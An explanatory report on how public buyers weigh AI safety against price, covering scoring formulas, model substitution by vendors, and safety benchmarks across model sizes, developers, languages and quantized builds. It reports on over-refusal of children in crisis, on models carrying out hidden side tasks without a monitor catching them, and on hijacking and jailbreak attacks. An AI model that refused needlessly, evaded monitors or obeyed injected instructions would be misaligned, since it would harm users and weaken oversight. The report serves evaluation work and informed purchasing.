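Public buyers can usually decide how much safety should count. An OECD survey of 56 jurisdictions found that most let buyers award contracts either on price alone or on price combined with other criteria. In the UK, a contract goes to the "most advantageous tender". The UK Government's *Module 7 assessment and award of contracts* explains that the law dropped the word "economically" from that phrase to make clear that the lowest price need not win. Under the *Procurement Act 2023*, a buyer must state the relative importance of its criteria and whether failing any of them disqualifies a bid. Such rules matter less for the many AI tools that institutions get without a formal competition.

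Under a lowest-price rule, the cheapest product that meets the specification wins the contract. If the specification doesn't mention safety, a safer product has no advantage.

Another option is to set a minimum safety standard, reject every bid that falls short, and choose the cheapest of the rest. The UK Government's *Bid Evaluation Guidance Note* (2021) says this works best when buyers know what minimum they need and don't care whether a bid exceeds it. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) proposes an automated version for AI models. Providers that meet a quality bar for the user's task bid their cost of answering, and the lowest bidder wins. The winner receives the amount of the second-lowest bid, so it gains nothing by misstating its costs. Users may pay less than under today's fixed prices when qualified providers have similar costs, and more when one provider is far cheaper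 than its nearest qualified rival.

The third option is a scored bid, in which price, function and safety each earn points and the highest total wins. Asker and Cantillon (2008), in *Properties of scoring auctions*, proved that a buyer does better with a score that reflects its true preferences than by setting a minimum quality and then choosing on price. Quality costs money, so when only price counts above the minimum, every vendor supplies exactly the minimum. A score encourages vendors to offer more when the improvement costs them less than it is worth to the buyer.

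The proof assumes that a contract can specify quality and that the buyer can enforce it. This is realistic for a chatbot's opening hours, but much less so for a promise of no more than two serious failures in 20,000 conversations, unless someone reads enough of the conversations to count the failures. A small agency that can check only whether a product passes a published test may do better with a minimum standard than with a detailed score based on vendors' promises.

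Even a buyer who can measure quality perfectly may do best by giving it fewer points than it is worth. Che (1993), in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions*, showed that this is true when the buyer can commit to the scoring rule in advance. Underrewarding quality limits the extra profit that vendors can make from being good at supplying it cheaply, so a rule that leans towards price is not always a mistake. But a charity choosing between two subscriptions at fixed list prices can't push either price down this way, so giving safety too little weight only risks buying the wrong one.

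### How a perfect safety score can lose

Suppose a school district scores bids for a homework tutor out of 100, with 40 points for price, 40 for function and 20 for safety. A bid's price score is 40 times the lowest price divided by its own price. Two vendors offer the same functions, but one uses a model that costs $2,000 a year and the other uses a safer model that costs $12,000. Staff time, training and everything else come to $58,000 for either bid.

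| What the district scores | Cheaper bid | Safer bid | Cheaper bid's lead on price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fees | $2,000: 40 points | $12,000: 6.7 points | 33.3 points |
| Total cost | $60,000: 40 points | $70,000: 34.3 points | 5.7 points |

If the district scores only the model fees, $12,000 for the safer bid and $2,000 for the cheaper one, the safer bid loses by 13.3 points even if it gets all 20 safety points and its rival gets none. If the district scores the total cost, $70,000 against $60,000, a safety lead of six points is enough for the safer bid to win. The difference is $10,000 in both cases, but the formula depends on the ratio between the prices, and the safer bid's model fees are six times its rival's while its total cost is only a sixth higher. With these weights, even a bid with a 20-point safety lead can win only if it costs less than twice as much as the cheaper one.

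This type of formula is common. Mondaq's *Evaluating price in tenders* quotes instructions from the UK government's Digital Marketplace for buyers to divide the lowest price by each supplier's price. According to the law firm SHMA, scoring prices against the cheapest offer was standard in the UK, but government guidance now discourages it and recommends dividing quality by cost instead. Dividing quality by cost wouldn't fix the mistake in this example, because on model fees alone, a cheaper bid with no safety points would earn 20 quality points per $1,000, while a safer bid with full marks would earn five.

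Scoring total cost doesn't guarantee that safety will affect the decision. The UK government's guidance warns that price may still decide the outcome when most bidders get similar quality scores. If the district's staff read two well-written safety statements and award them 14 and 16 points, the cheaper bid wins, even if its model is four times as likely to fail a pupil.

An irrelevant bid can also change the result. Monckton Chambers' *Random Effects of Scoring Price in a Tender Evaluation* (2015) describes a contest in which a very cheap offer changes which of two better bids wins. The same thing can happen in the district's competition:

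| Bid | Total cost | Function points | Safety points | Score with two bids | Score with three bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper | $60,000 | 40 | 12 | **92.0** | 72.0 |
| Safer | $70,000 | 40 | 16 | 90.3 | **73.1** |
| Very cheap | $30,000 | 15 | 2 | – | 57.0 |

The very cheap bid ranks last, but it halves the other two bids' price points and so halves the gap between their price scores. The safer of the two then wins, although neither of their vendors has changed its offer.

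The choice of scoring formula can change which supplier wins a tender. Stilger, Siderius and Van Raaij (2017), in *A Comparative Study of Formulas for Choosing the Economically Most Advantageous Tender*, applied 27 formulas to 382 real tenders from municipalities, hospitals and other public bodies. Two formulas produced the same winner in 62% to 100% of tenders, depending on the pair. Only 6.5% of the tenders were for IT, so the figures may differ for AI. They also describe a Dutch municipality that rejected its winning supplier for promising a feature that the product lacked. When the municipality ran the formula again without that supplier, the third-placed company beat the second-placed one.

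### What is it worth to prevent a failure?

A buyer can avoid these oddities by putting a money value on safety. Asker and Cantillon give the example of US highway authorities, which judge a road-building bid by its price plus a cost to road users for each day the work will take. For an AI tutor, the district could add to the price a cost for each serious failure it expects.

Suppose pupils have 20,000 sensitive conversations with the tutor each year, and the cheaper model produces eight serious failures while the safer one produces two. These rates are invented and may not reflect the differences between real models. The district would pay $10,000 more to prevent six failures, so the safer model is worth buying if an average failure costs more than about $1,667.

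If each failure costs $5,000, the cheaper bid totals $100,000 ($60,000 plus $40,000 of harm) and the safer bid totals $80,000 ($70,000 plus $10,000 of harm). The safer bid also wins by $20,000 if the district counts only the model fees, and a third bid can't change the order of these two.

The district probably won't know the failure rates, since a short trial can easily miss rare faults. Even a full year with each model might not show which is safer. If the two models were equally safe and produced ten failures between them, a split of eight to two or wider would still occur about 11% of the time.

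The district can still use its best guess. If it thinks the expensive model is equally likely to prevent six failures a year or none, it should expect to prevent three, and the break-even cost per failure doubles to about $3,333. The $10,000 may buy no extra safety, so a high price alone is a poor reason to choose the expensive model.

When a failure would do very severe harm, even a small reduction in risk can justify a higher price. If a failure would cost $1 million, preventing one every hundred years is worth $10,000 a year. The exact failure rates then matter less than whether the more expensive model is safer at all.

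The answer also depends on whose losses the district counts. Suppose the safer model costs $10,000 more and prevents six failures, each of which would cost the district $600 in staff time and complaints and do $5,000 of harm to the pupil and family. Preventing them saves the district only $3,600, so the cheaper model looks better in its accounts. When everyone's losses are counted, however, the safer model prevents $33,600 of harm. A department under pressure to balance its budget can therefore follow its rules correctly and still choose the model that leaves people worse off overall.

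This problem can be even worse for aid recipients. Someone whose location leaks from a charity's system may bear almost all of the harm, while the donors who fund the charity are unlikely to hear about the leak. Akerlof's brand-name remedy relies on dissatisfied customers going elsewhere, which aid recipients often can't do because they may have no other charity to turn to.

### The vendor's hidden choice of model

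A buyer can choose the safer bid and still end up with the cheaper model. If the vendor charges a fixed $70,000 for the tutor, it can make another $10,000 a year by replacing the $12,000 model with the $2,000 one. Economists call this moral hazard, because the vendor makes a choice that the buyer can't see and keeps the savings. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) describes the same incentive when customers pay a fixed price per token. In its example, a healthcare provider pays for the most advanced model to summarise medical notes, but the company selling the service secretly sends some of the notes to a cheaper one. Customers may attribute a poor summary to the normal randomness of language models.

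A vendor may also have good reasons to change models, since a newer one can be both cheaper and better. If the contract never named a model, the change doesn't break a promise. An incentive to switch to a cheaper model also isn't evidence that vendors of school or charity products do so.

There is some evidence that resellers offering unofficial access to well-known AI models, often at a discount, sometimes substitute other models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 model services from three such resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google but about 37% through the resellers. The resellers' harmfulness scores were sometimes lower than the official model's and sometimes nearly twice as high. The paper doesn't extend these findings to the other 14 resellers it identified,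 and its checks can't prove which model produced an answer. Still, a charity that buys access this way can't assume that the official model's safety results apply.

Hosted open-weight models raise a similar concern. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that a provider could save money by replacing a large model with a smaller or heavily quantized one, and could evade checks by mixing in answers from the real model. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test for this partial substitution, in which an auditor sends 200 requests and measures how unlikely each reply would be if it came from the advertised model. When the researchers replaced 10% of replies, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, for less than 16 cents in usage charges and a few minutes on a graphics processor. In the other three settings, the substitute was an older version of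 the same model, and detection rates ranged from almost zero to 42%. The auditor also needs the advertised model's weights, which rules out closed models such as GPT and Claude, and a school using a finished product usually can't query the underlying model directly.

Some overcharging is even harder to detect. A provider may have a model solve a problem several times, choose the most common answer, and charge for every attempt. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) shows that a provider can add unnecessary attempts and reorder them so that no audit can reliably detect the overcharging.

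Saig and colleagues recommend paying for results instead. In one of their experiments, the best contract paid nothing for a poor reply, a fixed amount for an ordinary one and extra for an exceptional one. Another AI model graded the replies. This works best when quality shows in individual replies, and is more difficult when failures are rare. The district would have to charge the tutor's vendor at least $1,667 for each serious failure, the same as the break-even cost, to cancel out the $10,000 the vendor could save. If the district discovers only one failure in ten, the minimum charge rises to $16,667. A small vendor might refuse that risk, or go bankrupt before paying.

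### The case for the cheaper model

The $10,000 saved by choosing the cheaper model could also do good. Suppose a charity runs an advice service at the same prices and failure rates. With the cheaper model, 20,000 conversations cost $60,000, or $3 each. If costs rise in step with use, the $10,000 would pay for about 3,333 more conversations. For the same money, the charity could therefore have 20,000 conversations with two serious failures using the safer model, or about 23,333 with just over nine using the cheaper one. The safer model is the better choice only if one failure does more harm than about 455 additional conversations do good. That is more likely to be true if the service advises people on threats to their lives than if it mostly tells them when a food bank is open.

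If a buyer can't afford the safer model, the alternative to the cheaper one may be no service, which can also harm people. A council without an AI assistant will have no chatbot errors, but some tenants will miss appeal deadlines because they couldn't reach anyone in the evening. If a cheap assistant helps ten tenants a year meet deadlines they would have missed, but causes eight others to miss theirs by giving them the wrong date, two more tenants meet their deadlines overall. If it helps only five and still misleads eight, the council would do better to buy nothing. Similarly, when sellers had no liability in Dulleck and colleagues' experiment, buyers would on average have earned more by refusing to trade.

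Counting tenants this way leaves out a moral difference. The eight tenants lost their appeals because they relied on the council, so they have a stronger complaint than people it merely failed to help. A council might reasonably require an assistant to do much more good than harm before launching it.

Some buyers can use both models. Suppose the school district's 20,000 sensitive conversations are a tenth of its pupils' conversations with the tutor, and model fees are proportional to use. Sending only the sensitive conversations to the safer model would bring the fees to $3,000, which is $1,000 more than using the cheaper model for everything. If the sorting worked perfectly, the district would still prevent all six failures, and the break-even cost would fall from $1,667 to $167 per failure. But software would have to recognise a sensitive conversation early enough to switch models, and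 pupils don't always say directly that they are in trouble.

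## Are cheaper models less safe?

Some cheap models are less safe than expensive ones, but price doesn't reliably show which ones. The leading developers' cheap models refuse harmful requests about as often as their expensive ones and handle conversations about self-harm about as well. But the cheap models are easier to hijack and make more mistakes when they act as agents. Very small open-weight models do worse with children, and some are even worse in languages other than English. Safety can also differ more between two developers' top models than between one developer's cheapest and most expensive models.

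This answer rests on many partial comparisons, most of which were not designed to study price. Expensive and cheap models often also differ in developer, size, release date and whether their weights are public. Any of these could cause a difference in safety that looks like an effect of price.

### How to draw a frontier

A buyer with a price, a capability score and a safety score for each model can rule out a model when another is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. The remaining models form the safety-capability-cost frontier.

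The capability and safety scores in the table below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026). The capability score is the result on HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI uses to grade answers to the kinds of questions clinicians ask. The safety scores are the shares of replies that stayed within OpenAI's rules on self-harm and on gore. OpenAI built these safety tests from cases that earlier models had handled badly, so everyday failure rates should be much lower. The price of GPT-5.5 comes from the comparison site LLMBase's *Model Comparison*, and those of Terra and Luna come from APIYI, a reseller, so buyers should confirm them with OpenAI.

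| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Capability, out of 100 | Safety: self-harm | Safety: gore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 60.5 | 94.5% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 / $30 | 51.8 | 91.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2 / $12 | 57.7 | 96.2% | 60.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 / $4.40 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | 55.7 | 95.4% | 58.5% |

Dashes mark missing figures. Sol's price is missing, but it should be higher than Terra's or Luna's, because OpenAI describes Terra as a lower-cost option and Luna as its most cost-efficient model.

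If the buyer measures safety by self-harm score, GPT-5.5 is not on the frontier, because Luna costs a twenty-fifth as much and does better on both capability and safety. Sol, Terra and Luna all remain on the frontier. Sol is the most capable, Terra has the best self-harm score and Luna is the cheapest, so the choice among them depends on how much the buyer values each quality.

If the buyer measures safety by gore instead, GPT-5.5 returns to the frontier with the best score of the four. But the difference between Sol and Luna on gore may not mean much. All the gore scores in OpenAI's table are consistent with a test of 65 prompts. If the test was that size, Luna did worse than Sol on only eight prompts. In the versions that OpenAI released for ChatGPT in August, Luna scored higher than Sol on gore, 86.5% to 76.5%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that update.

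GLM-5.2 has no scores because OpenAI's card compares only OpenAI's own models. A school choosing between Luna and GLM-5.2 would need another test that covered both. An open-weight model isn't always the cheaper option. At these prices, GLM-5.2 costs seven times as much as Luna for input and nearly four times as much for output.

### Government tests of open-weight models

Government testers compare models from different developers. In July 2026, CAISI published a comparison of GLM-5.2 with leading US models and other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier.

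How much capability a buyer would give up depends on the task. On one set of competition maths problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6%, between Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 97.1% and GPT-5.5 at 100%. On rewriting software tools in another programming language, it scored 41.7%, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for GPT-5.5. A school wanting help with algebra would lose much less than a council wanting to modernise its software.

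The safety results were mixed. CAISI hid 31 publicly available hijacking attacks in emails, calendar events and documents, and none worked on GLM-5.2. The model also seemed to withstand an automated attacker for longer than the other open-weight models, though not for as long as the closed US models. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, and public jailbreaks often made its replies less detailed. But it refused none of ten longer tasks that involved building working attacks on software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models, though less often than the other Chinese models.

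The hijacking result is the most relevant one for a town council that lets a model open its email, and it is encouraging. The biology result matters more to the public than to the council.

CAISI's test setup may explain part of the gap. CAISI ran the US models with their developers' filters, and ran GLM-5.2 with no added filters because an institution that hosts the model itself would get it that way. This is a fair comparison for such an institution, but it can't show whether Z.ai trained its model less carefully. A hosted version with filters might do better, but CAISI did not test one. Z.ai had not reported its own results for agent security or safeguards, so a buyer relying on the developer's figures would have had no information about either.

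A more capable model doesn't necessarily have better safeguards. Later in July, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on building attacks on software, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

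UK AISI has also measured what open and closed models cost to do the same work. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* pairs each open-weight model with an older closed model of similar skill at cyber tasks.

| | Opus 4.6 (closed) | GLM-5.2 (open) | Opus 4.5 (closed) | DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solved task | $15.17 | $6.12 | $12.50 | $0.28 |
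| A run of 100 million tokens | about $85 | about $46 | about $85 | $1.19 |

Opus 4.5 cost about 71 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro per token, but only 45 times as much per solved task. DeepSeek's model probably used more tokens on each task, although the two models' results come from different kinds of cyber test. Compared with GLM-5.2, Opus 4.6 cost 1.8 times as much per token and 2.5 times as much per solved task. Token prices would therefore have overstated the saving from DeepSeek's model and understated the saving from GLM-5.2, but both were cheaper per solved task.

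These savings may be smaller in other work. UK AISI tested only cyber skills, used advertised prices, and counted only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. That leaves out tasks the cheaper model sometimes fails, where someone has to notice the failure and redo the work.

### The developer and the release date

FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable way past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) put the cost at $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no reliable method against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

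Safeguards can differ more than 200-fold even among leading models, since all four are leading models and none is a budget one. The dollar figures measure how hard it is to find attacks with FAR.AI's own tools, and an expert could probably do better. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, and it warns that passing its test does not certify a model as secure. The test concerns people who want to cause mass harm, who will rarely be the users of a homework tutor. A developer that defends well against them may not have taken the same care to protect students, such as a lonely 14-year-old.

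KORA, a benchmark for child safety, is more relevant to schools. One AI model plays a child, and another judges the tested model's replies. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports results from early 2026 for models from nine developers. The median score was 75% for Anthropic's six models, 55% for OpenAI's and 13% for Mistral's. Anthropic's models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, all scored close together, and the weakest of them beat OpenAI's median. OpenAI's best and worst models were 53 points apart, so a school can't judge a model's safety by its developer alone.

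These results probably have the same limits that KORA listed in a later test of the apps children use. The child is simulated, the conversations are too short to show a slowly growing attachment, and the tests cover only English and the United States.

Release dates also complicate comparisons of price and safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out two months earlier, in all six categories of tests for users under 18. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks about hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. Astra is one of the most expensive models on the market, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens according to *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*. But it also had newer safety training than Sol, so these results can't show that the extra safety came from the higher price.

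Newer models aren't reliably safer. On KORA, GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2, and Grok's score fell by about 11 points over three releases. Google's Gemini 3 models scored lower than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is from Google's faster, cheaper Flash line. A school that upgraded from Gemini 2.5 Flash to a Gemini 3 model might have paid more for a less safe tutor.

### Small and large models from one developer

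The clearest way to isolate the effect of price is to compare a cheap and an expensive model that one developer released at about the same time. In October, Anthropic (2026) published results for its small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and the larger Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's July and August system cards give results for a similar pair, Luna and Sol. All scores in the table are out of 100, and a higher score means a safer model.

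| Models | Test | Cheaper model | More expensive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 | Refusing harmful tasks on a computer | 82.6 | 79.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 | Refusing harmful coding requests | 84.3 | 81.0 |
| Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 | Withstanding 15 hijacking attempts | 92.9 | 99.0 |
| Luna and Sol (August) | Self-harm, users under 18 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| Luna and Sol (August) | Eating disorders, users under 18 | 81.0 | 80.8 |
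| Luna and Sol (August) | Self-harm, long simulated conversations | 91.1 | 90.1 |
| Luna and Sol (July) | Not overwriting a user's data | 73 | 83 |

The small models did at least as well as the large ones on several of these tests, but their leads are slight. Anthropic's computer test had 112 tasks, so Haiku's lead over Opus is three or four tasks. Luna and Sol are within about a point of each other in the three conversation tests. These results suggest that a school that chose Luna over Sol for its tutor would give up very little safety on the risks OpenAI measured.

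The table shows a large gap in hijacking. Attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 7.1% of the time against Haiku and 1.0% of the time against Opus. If 20 attackers a year each made 15 attempts on a council's email agent, with the same chance of success as in the test, the probability that at least one would succeed would be about 77% with Haiku and about 18% with Opus. Anthropic tested the models without the extra protections it adds in its products, so the real risks should be lower.

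Haiku's risk also depends on the task. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time when Haiku was writing code, 4.0% when using software tools and 24.4% when operating a computer through the screen. A charity could let Haiku look up records through a software tool but still have good reason not to let it browse the web through the screen.

Luna's other weakness was in protecting existing data. On OpenAI's test, it finished the task correctly without overwriting anything it shouldn't in 32% of cases, compared with 44% for Sol. The test is deliberately hard, but the result matters if an agency wants to use the model to update residents' records.

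OpenAI also compared the factual accuracy of the August models with that of GPT-5.5 Instant, an earlier ChatGPT model, on questions likely to produce false statements. On difficult medical, legal and financial questions, Luna and Sol both cut the rate of factual errors by about 60% or more. On two broader sets of questions, Sol again cut it by about 60%, but Luna cut it by only about 30%. If those figures are right, Luna makes about 1.75 times as many errors as Sol on the broader sets. Luna might therefore do well on a tenant's legal question about an appeal deadline but get the library's opening hours wrong more often than Sol.

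This pattern may arise because even a small model can learn to recognise an openly harmful request, while spotting a hidden instruction in the middle of a long job takes more capability. But the pattern has exceptions. When OpenAI hid instructions in search results and the output of other tools, the mid-priced Terra did best, resisting 94.6% of the attacks, compared with 91.0% for Sol and 89.7% for Luna.

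Lower capability can also make a model safer, because a less capable model can do less damage when it misbehaves. Anthropic tested whether its models could carry out a harmful side task without an automated monitor catching them. On one test in which the monitor couldn't see the model's reasoning, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time and Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time. Haiku often declined to try, and the monitor caught most of its attempts. Small institutions have more pressing worries than hidden side tasks.

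An older cheap model can be a much worse choice than a new one. In the hijacking test where attackers succeeded 7.1% of the time against Haiku 5.5, they succeeded 83.2% of the time against Haiku 4.5. Yet Haiku 4.5 ranked first of the 32 models in KORA on education and academic integrity, and it scored 73% on academic dishonesty, against an average of 16%. Haiku 4.5 was therefore a very bad choice for an agent that reads a council's email, but an unusually good one for a tutor that shouldn't do pupils' homework for them.

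Most of these figures come from the companies that sell the models. Both companies publish unflattering results, which is some reason to trust them, but they also choose the tests. Independent comparisons are rarer. EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026) scores models on human rights, democracy, historical accuracy and harmful actions. In its preliminary results, the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 81 points and the larger Opus 4.6 79, while GPT-5.4 Mini got 74 and GPT-5.4 75. These differences are too small to be a reason to choose either size.

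The larger model does better in some results. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than the company's more capable Opus and Mythos models on alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intended.

### General safety scores and children

A buyer who looks for one safety score will probably find an average over general tests, which can hide large differences between models. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reproduced such averages for six developers' models. The averages ranged from 0.84 to 0.98 out of 1, but on HarmBench, one of the five tests behind them, GPT-5 scored 0.98 and Grok-4 scored 0.40. On SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 blunt requests, every model scored at least 0.92. Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* page now marks that test as saturated, meaning that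 it has become so easy that it no longer separates good models from better ones.

General tests can also rank models differently from tests about children. In OpenAI's July table, GPT-5.4 had the best self-harm score of seven OpenAI models, at 98.7%, and a perfect score on extremism. But *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models from several developers on risks to children and found that GPT-5.4 was the worst, with unacceptable replies to 58.0% of prompts. Claude Fable 5 was the best, at 2.3%. GPT-5.5 did much better than GPT-5.4 on *CAREBench*, although it had the worst self-harm score in OpenAI's table.

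Even benchmarks about children can disagree. KORA put GPT-5.4 near the top for online safety and for physical and legal safety, but on *CAREBench* the model failed most often in the eight of twelve categories that concern people who want to use it against children. A likely reason for the difference is that KORA simulates a child who talks to the model. Those eight categories matter a great deal to society, but a school choosing a tutor for its pupils should look first at the other four, in which the user is a child.

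Failure rates in those four categories can be much higher than the overall rate. Claude Fable 5 failed on 2.3% of prompts overall, but on 26% of those in which a young person treats the model as a therapist and 17% of those involving emotional dependency. GPT-5.5 failed on 44% of prompts involving emotional dependency and 39% of conversations involving major mental illness. These rates are more relevant than the overall figure to the pupil who types that nobody would notice if she were gone.

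Claude Opus 4.6 contributed 70% of the judges' combined score in *CAREBench*, which might have helped Anthropic's models, although the judges agreed with parents about as well as parents agreed with each other. The benchmark also rarely penalizes refusals, which is a bigger problem for a school choosing an AI tutor. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues graded an imaginary model that answers every prompt with "Sorry, I cannot help with that request", and 99.9% of its replies counted as acceptable, even though some of the prompts come from children in crisis.

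*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) counts a bare refusal as a failure. Its benchmark, KIDBench, consists of questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask, and replies are scored from 1 to 5 on qualities such as emotional support and suitability for the child's age. When a question about self-harm did not indicate that the user was a child, 83.8% of the replies refused without giving enough guidance.

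KIDBench also examined 65 replies to questions in which a parent or relative might be harming the child. About a quarter advised the child to talk to a parent or family member without warning that this person might be the one causing harm. A general safety test might never catch this mistake, which was especially common in replies from Meta's Llama models.

The 13 models in KIDBench include several that a school could afford. The closed ones are all from their developers' cheaper ranges (GPT-5-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite), and the open-weight ones range from very small to large. When nothing indicated that the user was a child, average scores ran from 2.74 for Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, to 3.31 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When the instructions gave the user's age as 7 to 11, every model scored above 3.8. The highest score was 4.98, for Qwen-3.6-27B, an open-weight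 model with 27 billion parameters, far fewer than GLM-5.2.

Stating the child's age raised scores by an average of 1.67 points, nearly three times the gap between the best and worst models when no age was given. KORA also found an average gain of 26 percentage points when the model was given the child's age. A school that pays for a better model but never tells it that the users are children may therefore be missing the larger improvement. The smaller Llama models gained little when the child's wording only hinted at their age, so a school that uses one of them has even more reason to state it.

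KIDBench did not include the most expensive models, so it can't show whether they would do better still. An AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave all the scores, and it may have scored DeepSeek's other model too highly. Scores fell by as much as 0.96 points during longer conversations, so results for single questions probably overstate how safe a tutor is after half an hour.

### Other languages

A model that is safe in English may be less safe in a language with less training material. Arif and colleagues translated their 500 questions into Mandarin, Hindi and Urdu, and had a native speaker check each translation. They then tested the models without indicating that the user was a child. Scores were significantly lower in Urdu than in the other three languages, and about the same in Hindi as in English on average.

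Those averages combine small and large models, which performed very differently. In Urdu, the weakest results came from Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-8B, which have three to eight billion parameters. In Hindi, Qwen-3-8B and the smaller Llama models also did much worse than in English. Several stronger models did at least as well in the other languages as in English.

This is the best evidence that the very cheapest models are less safe for people whom English-only tests leave out. *CAREBench*, for example, uses only English. The council in the earlier example would need separate checks in Somali, which KIDBench does not cover. A refugee charity might choose an eight-billion-parameter model so that it can run the model on its own computer and keep case files private. KIDBench tested children's questions rather than casework, but its results suggest that the charity should try such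 a model in its clients' languages before relying on it, even if it does well in English.

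## Does quantization make a model less safe?

A refugee charity that runs an open-weight model on its own computer will probably use a quantized copy, because the original needs more memory than the computer has. But published safety results usually describe the original. Kaya (2026) notes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that the chat models on laptops and phones are usually 4-bit copies, which a third party may have made with a single command. Kaya adds that most people check only whether the copy is still capable.

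Researchers have found that some quantized copies refuse harmful requests far less often than the original model, some refuse more often, and many hardly differ. Down to about four bits per weight, the number of bits is a poor predictor of how a particular copy will behave.

### How rounding saves memory

A weight stored in 16 bits can take up to 65,536 values, but one stored in four bits can take only 16. To use those 16 values well, quantization software divides the weights into small groups and gives each group its own scale, the distance between adjacent permitted values.

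If the largest weight in a group of five is 0.70 and the scale is 0.1, the permitted values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1. The software rounds each weight to the nearest of these values.

| Original weight | Stored whole number | Weight after rounding | Rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 3 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| −0.12 | −1 | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| 0.07 | 1 | 0.10 | +0.03 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
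| −0.46 | −5 | −0.50 | −0.04 |

The file stores the whole numbers and the scale, and the computer multiplies each whole number by the scale when it runs the model. If the largest weight were 2.10, the scale would be 0.3, and both 0.07 and −0.12 would round to zero. One large weight can therefore make the rounding coarser for its whole group, which is a reason to keep groups small.

A common group size is 64. At four bits each, those weights take 256 bits. The group's scale and an offset take another 32, so the average is 288 ÷ 64 = 4.5 bits per weight. For a model with 27 billion weights, the saving is large:

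- At 16 bits: 27 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 billion bytes, or 54 GB
- At 4.5 bits: 27 billion × 4.5 ÷ 8 = about 15 billion bytes, or 15 GB

The smaller copy fits on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Rounding further, from 4.5 to 2.8 bits per weight, saves much less memory. It shrinks the model by 6 GB, to about 9 GB.

Most of the safety tests cover three formats:

- GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. Its labels, such as Q8_0, Q4_K_M and Q2_K, give the rough number of bits.
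- AWQ uses sample text to find the weights that matter most, and rescales them before rounding so that they lose less.
- GPTQ rounds weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to make up for the errors so far, also with the help of sample text.

A single model can have dozens of quantized copies, known as builds, in these and other formats.

### Two audits of 4-bit builds

Many teams check whether a quantized build still writes well, and test its safety later or not at all. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether the quality check can replace the safety test, using 51 combinations of model and format from six open-weight models, the largest with about seven billion parameters. The quality check was a very poor substitute. Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds kept or improved their quality scores while their refusals of harmful requests fell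 by 12 to 68 percentage points.

The largest fall in refusal rate, 68 points, was in a GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, even though its score for similarity to reference texts rose by 8.5 points. A teacher who tried this build on a few lesson plans would have had no reason to suspect that it refused less often.

The GGUF builds changed much less, at least down to four bits.

| Format | Builds tested | Builds that kept their quality but refused at least 10 points less | Largest change in refusals, according to an AI judge |
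|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 points |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 points |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 points |

The falls of up to 68 points come from a separate measure of refusals, so they don't match the last column exactly. Some of the AWQ and GPTQ changes are very large on both measures. Q4_K_M did far better with a similar number of bits. But Kadadekar rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds after further safety checks, and warns against treating the format as safe by default.

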